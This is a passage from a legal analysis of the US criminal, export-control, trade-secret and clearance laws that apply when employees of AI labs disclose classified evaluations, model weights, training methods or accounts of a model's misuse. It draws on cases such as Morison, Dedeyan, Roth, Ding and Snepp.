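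The same rule applies to journalists and nonprofit groups that receive leaks. In *New York Times v. United States*, the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, Justice Byron White wrote that he would have "no difficulty" upholding newspapers' convictions under provisions including section 798, even where a court could not stop them publishing. The government has never prosecuted a traditional news organization for publishing leaked information, according to the Congressional Research Service. But it charged lobbyists in *Rosen*, and in 2024 WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange pleaded guilty to conspiring to obtain and disclose defense information. An AI safety nonprofit that published a leaked evaluation could not be confident that prosecutors would show it the restraint they have shown newspapers.

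### A cleared engineer who passes on an evaluation report

Suppose the NSA finds that an unreleased model can break into power-grid control systems and records this in a Secret report. A cleared engineer thinks her company will release the model anyway, so she emails the report to an uncleared researcher at a nonprofit. This is the easiest of the three cases to prosecute. Because the report is a document, prosecutors do not have to prove that she had reason to expect harm. Its Secret marking also helps show that the government held it closely and that she knew she was breaking the law.

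If she took a copy home first, prosecutors could add a charge under section 1924, the U.S. Code's *Unauthorized removal and retention of classified documents or material* (2023), without having to show that she gave the document to anyone. Section 1924 exempts providing documents to Congress, but that exemption does not apply to section 793. In 2016, prosecutors' first complaint against Harold Martin, an employee of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton who took home a large quantity of NSA material, charged him under sections 1924 and 641.

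Section 641 of the U.S. Code, *Public money, property or records*, is a theft law that also covers property being made under a government contract. The maximum sentence is ten years if the property is worth more than $1,000, taking the greater of its market value and its cost. Model weights that a company trained for an agency would easily exceed that threshold.

It is less clear whether copying a file counts as theft. In *Morison*, the Fourth Circuit upheld the theft convictions because Morison had taken the government's photographs and reports themselves, and it distinguished cases in which someone had only made copies. Other courts have treated information itself as a thing of value that a person can steal, so the engineer could not count on a defense of having only made a copy.

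Her colleagues may also be at risk if they fail to report a disclosure. In the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Dedeyan* (1978), Sahag Dedeyan, a civilian mathematician at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, wrote a Secret study for the Navy on defending reinforcements sent to Europe and took it home to proofread. While he was out, his cousin, a Soviet agent, photographed seventy pages. Dedeyan said that the cousin told him about eight months later and gave him $1,000, which he understood as payment for his silence. A jury convicted him under section 793(f) of failing to report what his cousin had done, and he was sentenced to three years.

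Dedeyan argued that the duty to report to a "superior officer" could not apply to someone outside the military and the government. The court held that the statute's word "whoever" covered him. So if two lab engineers are responsible for a classified file and one learns that the other has taken it without permission, she must promptly report it or risk prosecution, even if she sympathizes with his reasons. Prosecutors seldom use the subsection's other offense, gross negligence. As of 2023, the Congressional Research Service had found only one such charge since 2000.

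### A cryptography researcher

Section 798 would matter most to the researchers whose work the NSA now wants to control. This part of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to reveal classified information about any "code, cipher, or cryptographic system" of the United States or a foreign government, or about communications intelligence. Prosecutors need not prove that the information relates to national defense, and the section has no separate rule for spoken information.

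The Congressional Research Service reads section 798 as requiring a disclosure that harms US interests or benefits a foreign government at US expense. On another reading, that condition applies only to using the information, not to communicating or publishing it. A researcher could not safely rely on the Service's more lenient reading.

Suppose a lab employee finds a faster attack on a public cipher that banks, phones and the US government all use. She could argue that the statute protects government systems, not mathematics about a public standard. A prosecutor could reply that the attack reveals a weakness in the government's own communications. If the agency has classified the result, both arguments are plausible, and she would be taking a serious risk by discussing it with an outside co-author.

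The section defines classified information as information that a federal agency has specifically designated, for national security reasons, for limited distribution. Unlike the executive order on classification, it does not require the government to own or control that information. The NSA might therefore argue that its designation is enough to make even a private lab's discovery classified. But a definition in a criminal statute does not obviously give an agency power to restrict information it otherwise could not classify.

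### Information a company made for itself

Section 793 has no ownership requirement, so information that officials could not classify might still be national defense information. *Dedeyan* gives the government some support for this argument. It did not matter in that case that the defendant had written the study himself, or that nobody had fully followed the classification procedure. But he had written it under a Navy contract, and a Navy official had approved the Secret marking.

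A training recipe that a company developed with its own money is a harder case for the government. The company holds it closely, but the question in *Morison* was whether the government did. Dedeyan's jury was told that information did not relate to national defense if the public could lawfully obtain it and the government had made no effort to guard it. An unpublished recipe that only the company guards meets the second condition but not the first.

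The government would also have to show that the recipient was not entitled to the information. In *Morison*, the classification rules determined who was entitled. Without classification, the company's own policy may be the only basis for deciding this, and a judge should hesitate to let a private employer decide who commits espionage. A secrecy prosecution over purely commercial research would therefore be weak, though other laws, covered in the next section, might apply.

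A lab's voluntary agreement to withhold a result could strengthen an Espionage Act case against an employee who discloses it, even if nobody has classified the result. If the NSA asks a lab to restrict a code-breaking result and the lab agrees, the government can say that it has tried to guard the information. Employees who know about the request would also find it harder to deny that they had reason to expect harm from disclosure.

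### Classification after the event

Officials may classify a result weeks after researchers have discussed it with others. Section 798 covers only information that an agency has designated "at the time of a violation". If the cryptography researcher tells a friend about her result on Monday and the NSA classifies it on Friday, she has not broken section 798, but she may break it if she tells someone else the following Monday.

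FBI Director James Comey made a similar distinction in 2016 when he described the review of Hillary Clinton's private email server. He separated 110 emails that contained classified information when they were sent or received from about 2,000 that agencies classified only later.

She has less certainty under Section 793, which does not depend on classification. The Monday conversation might have revealed defense information even without a marking. Later classification cannot make a lawful conversation criminal, but prosecutors could offer it as evidence that the information was sensitive all along. They would still have to prove what she knew on Monday, and officials' Friday decision is poor evidence of that.

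Section 1924 punishes removing classified material, so it should not cover notes that an employee took home before officials classified them. But if she keeps them, section 793 may require her to return them when an official demands them, or without being asked if the classification has made her possession unauthorized. A researcher with old notebooks or an email archive may not know which rule applies to her.

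Information that has become public is harder for the government to protect. A leak does not declassify anything, but jurors must find that the government held the information closely. The Congressional Research Service attributes the reduced charges against Drake to the discovery that much of what he disclosed was already public.

### Nuclear information and foreign recipients

Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it is created. Zhang and Henderson give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information in 1976. The government classified his work.

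The most serious Atomic Energy Act charge requires intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, so it would not fit a safety tester reporting a problem. The ten-year offense in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* requires reason to believe that someone "will" use the data for either purpose, which is harder to prove than the "could" in section 793.

Section 2277 has no such condition. Under the U.S. Code, it applies to anyone who has worked for a contractor of any federal agency, so one ordinary federal contract could extend it to a lab's whole workforce. A tester might break this provision by putting a model's credible weapon design into a bug report that uncleared colleagues could read, if she had reason to believe the design was Restricted Data. The penalty is only a fine, but she would still have a criminal conviction.

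Section 783 would matter more if the government took over a lab. The U.S. Code applies it to employees of any corporation in which the United States owns most of the stock, but not to those of an ordinary private contractor. The section also allows prosecution up to ten years after a person leaves the job.

Section 794, the main spying offense, counts any citizen of a foreign country as a foreign recipient, and many AI researchers are foreign citizens. *Gorin* requires bad faith, so talking to a foreign colleague is not automatically spying. But an employee who meant the information to help the colleague's government could face life in prison. The law allows a death sentence for some offenses, including those that directly concern cryptographic information.

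### The case for strict rules

These statutes are severe partly because foreign governments want the same information that a well-meaning employee might publish. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) argues that AI labs have become strategic sites but still protect themselves like ordinary technology companies. Arnold, a political scientist who has also written about the harms of excessive secrecy, relies on an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyze a data center and a technique that reconstructs a small model's architecture from its hardware's power use.

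He proposes leaving low-risk models unregulated. For intermediate-risk models, the state would enforce secrecy for sensitive assets such as weights and new algorithms. It would treat the most dangerous models and the methods for building them as state secrets, and require clearances for the staff who work on them.

Arnold writes about spies, but his argument also applies to some disclosures by whistleblowers. A foreign lab can use a training recipe equally well whether an agent stole it or an employee posted it to make a point about safety, and a court cannot undo the damage after publication. That is a good reason for strict rules on weights, training methods and working cyberattacks.

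Keeping foreign labs from building better models is a much stronger reason to punish someone who releases weights than someone who reveals that an agency used a model illegally or that a company hid a failed safety test. A foreign lab would learn little from either fact about how to build a better model. Section 793 does not make this distinction, and any of these disclosures carries the same ten-year maximum sentence if it contains national defense information.

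Critics call the statute overbroad, meaning it punishes too much legitimate speech along with disclosures Congress may forbid. The Fourth Circuit in *Morison* thought this problem was solved by requiring that the information be closely held and its disclosure potentially damaging. Judge James Dickson Phillips agreed with the result but wrote that the government must actually prove potential harm. Otherwise, he warned, the Espionage Act would become "the simple Government Secrets Act" that Congress had refused to pass.

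This safeguard depends on judges and juries being willing to question the government's account of the danger. The Congressional Research Service found that courts usually accept that account with little discussion. They may be especially likely to do so with AI safety findings, because a description of how a model fails can often help someone make it fail. An engineer who revealed that a military model mistakes ambulances for armored vehicles under certain conditions would be warning the public about a danger to civilians, but she would also be telling an enemy how to confuse the model, and a jury could convict her on that ground.

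## Can disclosing weights or technical data be a crime when nothing is classified?

Disclosing unclassified information can be a crime under export law and trade-secret law, with maximum sentences of ten to twenty years. Both fit a company's own research better than the Espionage Act does. Either law can cover model weights and training recipes, but because they mainly protect technical information, they usually don't cover a plain account of what a company or an agency did with a model.

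### The Commerce and State Department rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial goods, software and "technology", including much that has military uses. "Technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. The rules apply to almost anything of US origin, but an exporter usually needs a license only for items on a control list. Unlisted items, known as EAR99, can go to most of the world without a license. The exceptions include embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, blacklisted recipients, and forbidden uses such as military intelligence work for China or Russia.

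The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other items on the US Munitions List. "Technical data" is the information required to design, build, operate, test or modify those items. The definition excludes principles that schools commonly teach and general descriptions of what a system is for, but it includes any invention under a patent secrecy order.

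Under both sets of rules, a conversation can be an export. If an engineer in San Francisco explains controlled technology to a colleague who is a foreign person, the law treats the conversation as an export to the colleague's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum do not count as foreign persons, so explaining the same technology to an American reporter in Washington is not in itself an export.

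University scientists can often discuss their work freely because the Commerce rules exempt fundamental research, meaning work that researchers ordinarily publish and share. A frontier lab that keeps its methods secret cannot rely on that exemption.

| | Commerce (EAR) | State (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Technology, mostly for items on the control list | Technical data about items on the Munitions List |
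| Country of a foreign colleague | Most recent citizenship or permanent residence | Every past or present citizenship, and any permanent residence |
| When an exporter needs a license | Depends on the item, country, recipient and use | For almost every foreign recipient |
| Published information | Outside the rules | Outside the rules, but the State Department expects approval before release |
| Maximum for a willful violation | 20 years and $1 million | 20 years and $1 million |

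If an AI lab shares controlled technical data with a researcher who was born in China and is now a Canadian citizen living in Toronto, the Commerce rules treat this as an export to Canada only. The State Department's rules treat it as an export to China as well, and the department generally refuses licenses for China.

Most frontier models are not weapons, so the Commerce rules are more likely to apply. The State Department's rules could cover a model that a contractor adapted for a weapon system, and could also cover safety testing. A Lawfare article warned that even an informal talk with a foreign national about how a model could help someone weaponize anthrax might be an export that needs government authorization. A Just Security article argues that frontier models can probably generate information that both sets of rules control. A tester who posts such an output in a bug tracker that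 foreign colleagues can read may therefore have exported it.

### Willfulness and the Roth case

A violation is a crime only if the person acted willfully. The government can still impose civil penalties for violations that are not willful. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 caps them at $300,000, since raised for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. The maximum under the State Department's rules is more than $1.2 million per violation.

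*United States v. Roth* (2011) is the leading case on what willfulness means for research staff. J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, worked on an unclassified Air Force project that used plasma devices to control the flight of drones. He gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to the project's data and took project documents on a lecture trip to China. A university export officer had warned him that export rules covered the work. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

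Roth argued on appeal that prosecutors should have to prove he knew the data was on the Munitions List. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee and nearby states, held that they had to prove only that he knew his conduct was unlawful.

This standard protects an insider who made an honest mistake, but not one who ignored a warning. A lab employee who has taken export training, or whose compliance team has told her that a file may not leave the country, would have trouble claiming ignorance. She could be guilty without knowing which export-control category the file fell into.

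### The rise and fall of category 4E091

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put model weights on the export control list for the first time, in a new category, 4E091. The category covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations, including fine-tuning. The bureau used the amount of computation used in training as a rough proxy for a model's ability.

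The rule included a worked example of how to count operations. Training a simple network with N weights on D pieces of data takes about 6 × N × D operations. By that arithmetic, a model with a trillion weights would cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion pieces of data.

Exporters would have needed a license for every country, and the bureau would normally have refused one for any country outside a group of 18 partners such as Britain, Japan and Germany. It exempted deemed exports to employees of companies based in the United States or those countries, so a foreign researcher at an American lab could have kept handling the weights. The category did not cover training methods or model architectures, because the bureau reasoned that a foreign rival could not use them to produce strong weights without thousands of advanced chips.

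Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The rule stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect and formally rescinded it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) confirms that the rescission also removed category 4E091.

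### The June 2026 order and the position in December

While 4E091 was dormant, the Commerce Department controlled models with an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular transaction. The letter it sent Anthropic on June 12, 2026 covered the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models and every foreign person anywhere. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement that this included "foreign national Anthropic employees". Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

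The letter cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found both uses unprecedented. The Commerce Department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and it had concluded in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

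The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the same objection in more detail. A deemed export requires someone to release technology, and a person who types a question into Fable never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The essay accepts, however, that access to the weights probably is a release. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) also calls weights the clearest fit for export control, because they are the technology itself.

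The order was therefore strongest in its effect on insiders and weakest in its effect on customers. For the two weeks in which it fully applied, an American engineer at Anthropic who gave a Canadian teammate a copy of the Mythos 5 weights may have made an illegal export, although no official had classified anything. She might have had one technical defense, because the Commerce rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports. If a court treated weights as object code, handing them to a foreign colleague inside the United States would not be an export, though sending them abroad still would.

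Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on June 26 the department lifted the Mythos 5 requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later withdrew the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. An Anthropic customer had sued to overturn the order, but the withdrawal removed most of what the customer was challenging.

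In December 2026, no control-list category covers model weights as such. They probably fall under EAR99, the class for unlisted items, so a person could send them to a friend in Germany without an export license, though not to a Chinese military intelligence unit. The government could change that overnight for any one company. Emil Michael, the defense official on the president's AI task force, has threatened to use export controls against labs that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

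Employees may not know which legal restrictions apply to them. The government sends "is informed" letters to companies in confidence, and the public read the June letter only because Bloomberg published it. In October, the administration had still not released its framework for AI models, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. This secrecy makes a willful violation harder to prove against ordinary staff, but not against the few people who have read the letter.

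### Does a leak count as publication?

The Commerce rules don't cover information that the public can freely get. An insider who posts weights on the open internet could therefore argue that she published them, and that the rules stopped applying at that moment. As of December 2026, no court has ruled on this argument for model weights.

The wording of the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* favors the insider. It treats unclassified technology or software as published when someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is one way to do this, and the rule does not require the person who posts it to have permission. The rule also covers sending a manuscript or data set to an editor, even a foreign one, for publication.

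Old official guidance supports the same reading. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) included a question from a researcher whose Energy Department grant required approval before publication. The Commerce Department answered that its rules did not cover the paper despite this requirement, but that she might face penalties under other laws if she broke the terms of the grant. Commerce has since dropped these answers from the regulation, but it has not added a rule that unauthorized publication does not count as publication.

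A prosecutor could argue that a leaker is in a different position from the researcher in that example, who was publishing her own work. Stolen weights still belong to the company, which can sue people who copy or use them, so they are arguably not available "without restrictions". The government would add that a thief should not be able to end an export control by violating it on a large enough scale. The 2025 rule gives this view some support, because it described closed models as ones that only developers, their partners and "malicious actors that have stolen the weights" could use. That suggests the bureau did not think theft made a model open.

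The leaker has the stronger argument, at least in a criminal case, because courts usually read an unclear criminal rule in the defendant's favor. But her defense covers only the public posting. If she first sends the file privately to a contact in Beijing who promises to upload it, she has exported unpublished technology, even if the contact later publishes it. The definition also applies only to unclassified information, so it would not help her if officials had already classified the weights.

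Enforcement does little to stop weights from spreading once they are public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of them at that point. A government that wanted to deter leaks would have a strong reason to prosecute the first person to post the weights.

The leaker's position is much worse under the State Department's rules. Their definition of the public domain covers unlimited release in any form only if the responsible US agency has first approved it. In 2015 the department proposed to state that unauthorized release does not put data in the public domain, and argued that this was already the law. It never finished that rule, but in 2013 it had already told Defense Distributed, a Texas group that designed 3D-printable guns, to take its files offline while officials decided whether they were technical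 data. The group had created the files itself. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to block the department's policy while the group's lawsuit went on, and the government settled two years later.

### Code as speech

Publishing is also speech, and a case from the 1990s dispute over encryption bears on whether the government can require a license for it. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he needed an export license. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that the source code was expression because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. It struck down the licensing scheme as a prior restraint that gave officials too much discretion and did not give applicants prompt access to a judge.

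The decision has little legal force because the full court withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. The government then loosened its encryption rules before any rehearing took place.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had challenged export rules that restricted him from posting encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The court said that judges should also weigh what the code can do when it runs, and it sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were valid.

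*Junger* is consistent with Mark and Scher's view that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment safeguards anyway. Bernstein and Junger had written or lawfully obtained what they wanted to publish. An insider who takes her employer's files has a much weaker claim to First Amendment protection, even if a court decides that weights are speech.

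### Weights, a recipe and an account of misuse

Weights carry the greatest export risk of anything an insider might disclose. They were the only part of a model that 4E091 covered, and they are easy to copy. The legality of sending them abroad now depends mostly on who receives them and whether the Commerce Department has written to the company.

A training recipe is information for developing a model, and since models are not on the control list, the recipe probably isn't either. But a recipe can be controlled if it concerns something the list already covers. The list includes technology for developing "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's defenses, and technology for tools that break encryption. A description of how a lab trained its model to attack ciphers could therefore need a license, even if the lab had never worked for the government. The intrusion software entry exempts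 "vulnerability disclosure", but the rules define that as telling people responsible for fixing the flaw, so telling a newspaper would not qualify.

If an insider tells the public that an agency used a lab's model to read Americans' private messages, but not how the model works, the disclosure contains nothing that anyone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The same is true of a statement that a company released a model after it failed a safety test. The State Department's exclusion for general descriptions of function or purpose supports the same conclusion. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, limited technical data to information "significantly and directly related" to specific items on the Munitions List.

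The legal risk grows as an insider adds evidence to a disclosure. Screenshots of a targeting system's controls may be technical data, which includes information about how to operate a weapon. Test logs may contain working attack code. A journalist will want these details to check the story, but disclosing them turns an account of misuse into a possible export offense.

### Trade-secret crimes and the Ding case

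Export law concerns foreign recipients, but the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to take a company's trade secrets for anyone's benefit. A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Frontier weights and training recipes almost certainly qualify.

The ordinary trade secret offense, 18 U.S.C. 1832, carries up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly took, copied or passed on the secret without authority, intended to convert it to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. Section 1831, which carries up to fifteen years, applies when the defendant intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent, and the benefit need not be economic.

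In the leading AI prosecution, a federal jury in San Francisco in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. For about a year from May 2022, Ding copied text from confidential files into the notes application on his Google laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models. Meanwhile he was discussing a senior job with one Chinese AI company and founding another. He also applied to a talent program backed by the Shanghai government.

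Ding stood to gain personally, and the evidence of Chinese government interest was strong. A person who gives a reporter one document to expose a danger has a real defense to the ordinary trade-secret offense, because she does not intend to give anyone an economic benefit. The defense is weaker for someone who posts weights online, since rival companies would obviously gain and a jury could infer that she intended it. An account of misuse may not involve a trade secret. Some companies would argue that their government contracts and failed tests are valuable secrets, but prosecutors would struggle to show that a person who revealed them meant anyone to profit.

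### Immunity for confidential reports

In 2016, Congress gave whistleblowers immunity from prosecution and lawsuits under federal and state trade-secret laws, which the retaliation laws do not provide. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), the immunity covers disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers including the secret in a court filing made under seal. Contractors and consultants have the same protection as employees.

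The whistleblower immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act has several gaps that matter in AI work. It does not cover disclosures to the press, a safety nonprofit, the public or foreign regulators. An engineer in California who sent a lab's test results to the European Commission, for example, could not rely on it. The immunity also requires a suspected violation of law, and many of the worst things a lab could do with a frontier model may be legal. A researcher who tells a senator's office that her company is training a model it cannot control may have to identify a law that the training breaks.

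The immunity also does not excuse unlawful access to the files. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance employee who had carried boxes of documents out of his office said he had given them to his lawyer to report wrongdoing. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's trade-secret suit at the outset, because the employee had to support his immunity defense with facts. The judge also ordered him to return the documents. An insider who takes only the few pages that show the violation, and gives them straight to a lawyer, would have a much better case than one who downloads a whole project folder.

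The provision protects an engineer only against trade-secret claims. She keeps her immunity when she reports a crime to a state attorney general, even if the report contains her company's most valuable training method. But if the report also contains defense information, she can still face charges under the Espionage Act, because a state attorney general is not normally entitled to receive that information.

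## What can be done to an insider without a prosecution?

The government can punish an insider without charging her with a crime. It can sue her for breaking her secrecy agreement, claim the money she earns from a book, withdraw her clearance, or have a court dismiss her own lawsuit because it involves secrets. None of these measures requires a jury to find that she did any harm, and in a clearance case a judge might never examine the government's reasons.

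### The secrecy agreement

Anyone who receives a clearance must sign Standard Form 312, the Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement, before seeing classified information. The agreement is a contract with the United States, so it still binds a lab employee after she changes jobs or the lab closes. She promises not to reveal classified information without verifying that the recipient is authorized to receive it. The promise lasts for life unless the government releases her in writing.

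The form covers unmarked documents and conversations. It also covers information that meets the standards for classification while officials are still deciding whether to classify it. A signer who is unsure whether a fact is classified must ask an official before disclosing it.

An insider who breaks her nondisclosure agreement can lose her clearance and her job. The government can also ask a court to order her not to disclose. By signing the agreement, she assigns to the government any payment she receives for an unauthorized disclosure. In a civil suit, the government only has to show that she more likely than not broke the agreement, whereas prosecutors must prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt.

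The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 required agencies to include a notice about whistleblowing in their secrecy agreements, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2013) added it to section 10 of the agreement form. Under the wording in the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information*, the agreement does not "supersede, conflict with, or otherwise alter" the signer's existing obligations, rights or liabilities, including those relating to communications to Congress, reports to an inspector general and other whistleblower protections.

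The notice preserves the signer's rights and liabilities under other laws, including liability under the Espionage Act, but creates no new rights. Section 10 does not permit an engineer to give a classified report to whichever congressional staffer they choose, because other statutes determine which reporting channels are lawful.

### Review before publication

People with access to sensitive compartmented information sign Form 4414 in addition to Form 312. Form 4414 requires them to submit for review any writing, including fiction, that contains or purports to contain such information or describes the activities that produce it. Form 312 has no review requirement. The CIA and the NSA also have their own review rules. An engineer with an ordinary Secret clearance might never have to submit a paper, but a colleague on a compartmented NSA project could have to do so for the rest of her life.

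The leading case is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a CIA officer who had served in Saigon, had promised to send his writing to the agency before publication, but he published a book about the American evacuation without doing so. The government accepted, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained nothing classified. The Supreme Court still imposed a constructive trust on his profits, which treats money held by one person as belonging to another. Snepp had to hand over about $140,000. The Court reasoned that foreign sources would lose confidence in the CIA if its officers decided for themselves what was safe to publish.

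The rule also applies to people who got access to secrets through private employers. Edward Snowden, who had worked for NSA contractors, published a memoir in 2019 without submitting it for review. The following year a federal court in Virginia awarded the government more than $5 million from the book and his paid speeches.

Five former government employees challenged the review system in *Edgar v. Haines*, arguing that the agencies' rules were vague, gave reviewers too much discretion and set no firm deadlines. One of them, the former counterterrorism investigator Mark Fallon, had waited about eight months for the Defense Department to review his book on interrogation. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit upheld the rules as reasonable under *Snepp*, and in 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

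An eight-month delay matters more to a researcher warning about a particular frontier model than to a memoirist, because the company could replace the model before the researcher can publish. The government's claim on earnings is a weak deterrent to a researcher who posts a report online for free, because there are no profits to take.

### Losing a clearance

For most cleared staff, losing the clearance matters more than any lawsuit. Every employer that does classified work relies on the government's decision about who is eligible for a clearance, so an engineer who loses hers cannot simply continue that work at a competitor. If the government classified most frontier AI work, the loss could shut her out of the field.

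Her company cannot revoke her clearance, but it can start the process of revoking it. The industrial security rules require contractors to report adverse information about their cleared staff, and a resentful manager may describe a safety complaint as a security lapse. The company can also end her access at any time by deciding she no longer needs it. If it dismisses her while an inquiry is open, the government may stop working on the case because she no longer has an employer to sponsor her. Her next employer then finds an unresolved security concern on her record.

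Contractors' employees have a right to a hearing because of *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), in which the Supreme Court ruled for William Greene, an aeronautical engineer. He had lost his job after the Navy withdrew his access to classified information based on statements from people he could not question. President Dwight Eisenhower responded in 1960 with Executive Order 10865. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), the order requires written reasons, a chance to respond and appear in person, and an opportunity to cross-examine adverse witnesses. An agency head can skip these steps if they would endanger national security, as the Energy Department did in 2008 with a physicist at a contractor-run laboratory.

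Outside the executive branch, an insider has little chance of contesting the reasons for a clearance decision. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a man had lost his job at a naval facility because the Navy denied him a clearance over his criminal record. The Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, could not review the merits of the denial. The Court reasoned that a clearance decision predicts whether someone might compromise secrets, and that outsiders without security expertise could not reasonably second-guess that prediction. The board could still check whether the job required a clearance and whether the agency had followed its procedures.

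Lower courts have since applied *Egan* to lawsuits, including constitutional claims. Judge Katsas's opinion in *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland* describes how the FBI revoked an agent's clearance after he failed three polygraph examinations, then fired him because his job required a clearance. Singh writes in *National Security or Nothing to See* that Lee had earlier been a confidential source exposing the bureau's polygraph practices. Lee argued that the revocation was retaliation. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that *Egan* barred all his claims, without deciding whether the FBI had retaliated.

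In April 2026, the Seventh Circuit relied on *Egan* in ruling against a former Homeland Security employee who said the department had stalled his clearance because he had complained of disability discrimination, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026).

There is a serious argument for courts' restraint in reviewing clearance decisions. A judge who wrongly restores a clearance may let a spy back into a weapons program, and the evidence against the person may come from a source the government cannot reveal. But that restraint also protects an official who retaliates, because the court will not ask whether the stated reason was the real one.

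### What section 3341(j) offers instead

In 50 U.S.C. 3341(j), Congress forbade agency officials to act against a person's clearance because she made a lawful disclosure to certain recipients, including an inspector general, the head of her agency and the director of national intelligence. She must reasonably believe that the information shows a violation of law, an abuse of authority, gross waste or a specific danger to public safety. Since 2018 the protection has extended to contractors' employees.

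Someone who loses a clearance has 90 days to appeal within the agency that took it away. She has to show that her disclosure contributed to the decision. The agency can still win by showing that it would probably have made the same decision without the disclosure, and reviewers must give "the utmost deference" to its assessment of the threat to national security. If she wins, she can receive back pay and up to $300,000 in compensatory damages. If she loses, she can take the case to a panel of three inspectors general, whose recommendations the agency head may reject.

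The statute gives the insider no right to court review of the merits. In *Lee*, the D.C. Circuit left open the possibility that Congress could restrict the executive's discretion over clearances, but here Congress kept the appeal inside the executive branch. Agencies can also suspend a clearance for up to a year during an investigation, sometimes longer, without any right to appeal under this provision. An AI researcher suspended for a year would miss the training of several newer models.

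### When the insider sues

Some claims don't depend on a clearance decision. Suppose a lab fires an engineer for reporting that an agency used its model unlawfully, and she sues the lab for retaliation. The government can still end the case through the state-secrets privilege, a rule that keeps evidence out of court when disclosing it would endanger national security. The process usually runs as follows:

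1. The government joins the lawsuit if it is not already a party. The head of the department responsible for the secret considers the matter personally and files a formal claim, often with a classified explanation for the judge alone.
2. The judge decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose something that must stay secret. The more the engineer needs the evidence, the harder the judge should look at the government's claim. Once the judge accepts it, however, her need cannot outweigh the secrecy.
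3. The judge excludes the evidence for both sides.
4. The judge decides whether the case can continue. It ends if the engineer cannot prove her claim without the evidence, if the lab needs the evidence for a valid defense, or if any trial would risk revealing the secret.

At the fourth step, she can lose even if she has enough unclassified evidence of her own. The lab might say it fired her for mishandling a classified file, and the judge may dismiss her case after finding that the lab needs the file to prove this.

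The Supreme Court set out the modern rule on the state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilians had died in the crash of an Air Force bomber that was testing secret electronic equipment, and their widows sought the accident report. The Court upheld the government's refusal without reading the report. When it became public decades later, it contained evidence of poor maintenance but no details of the secret equipment.

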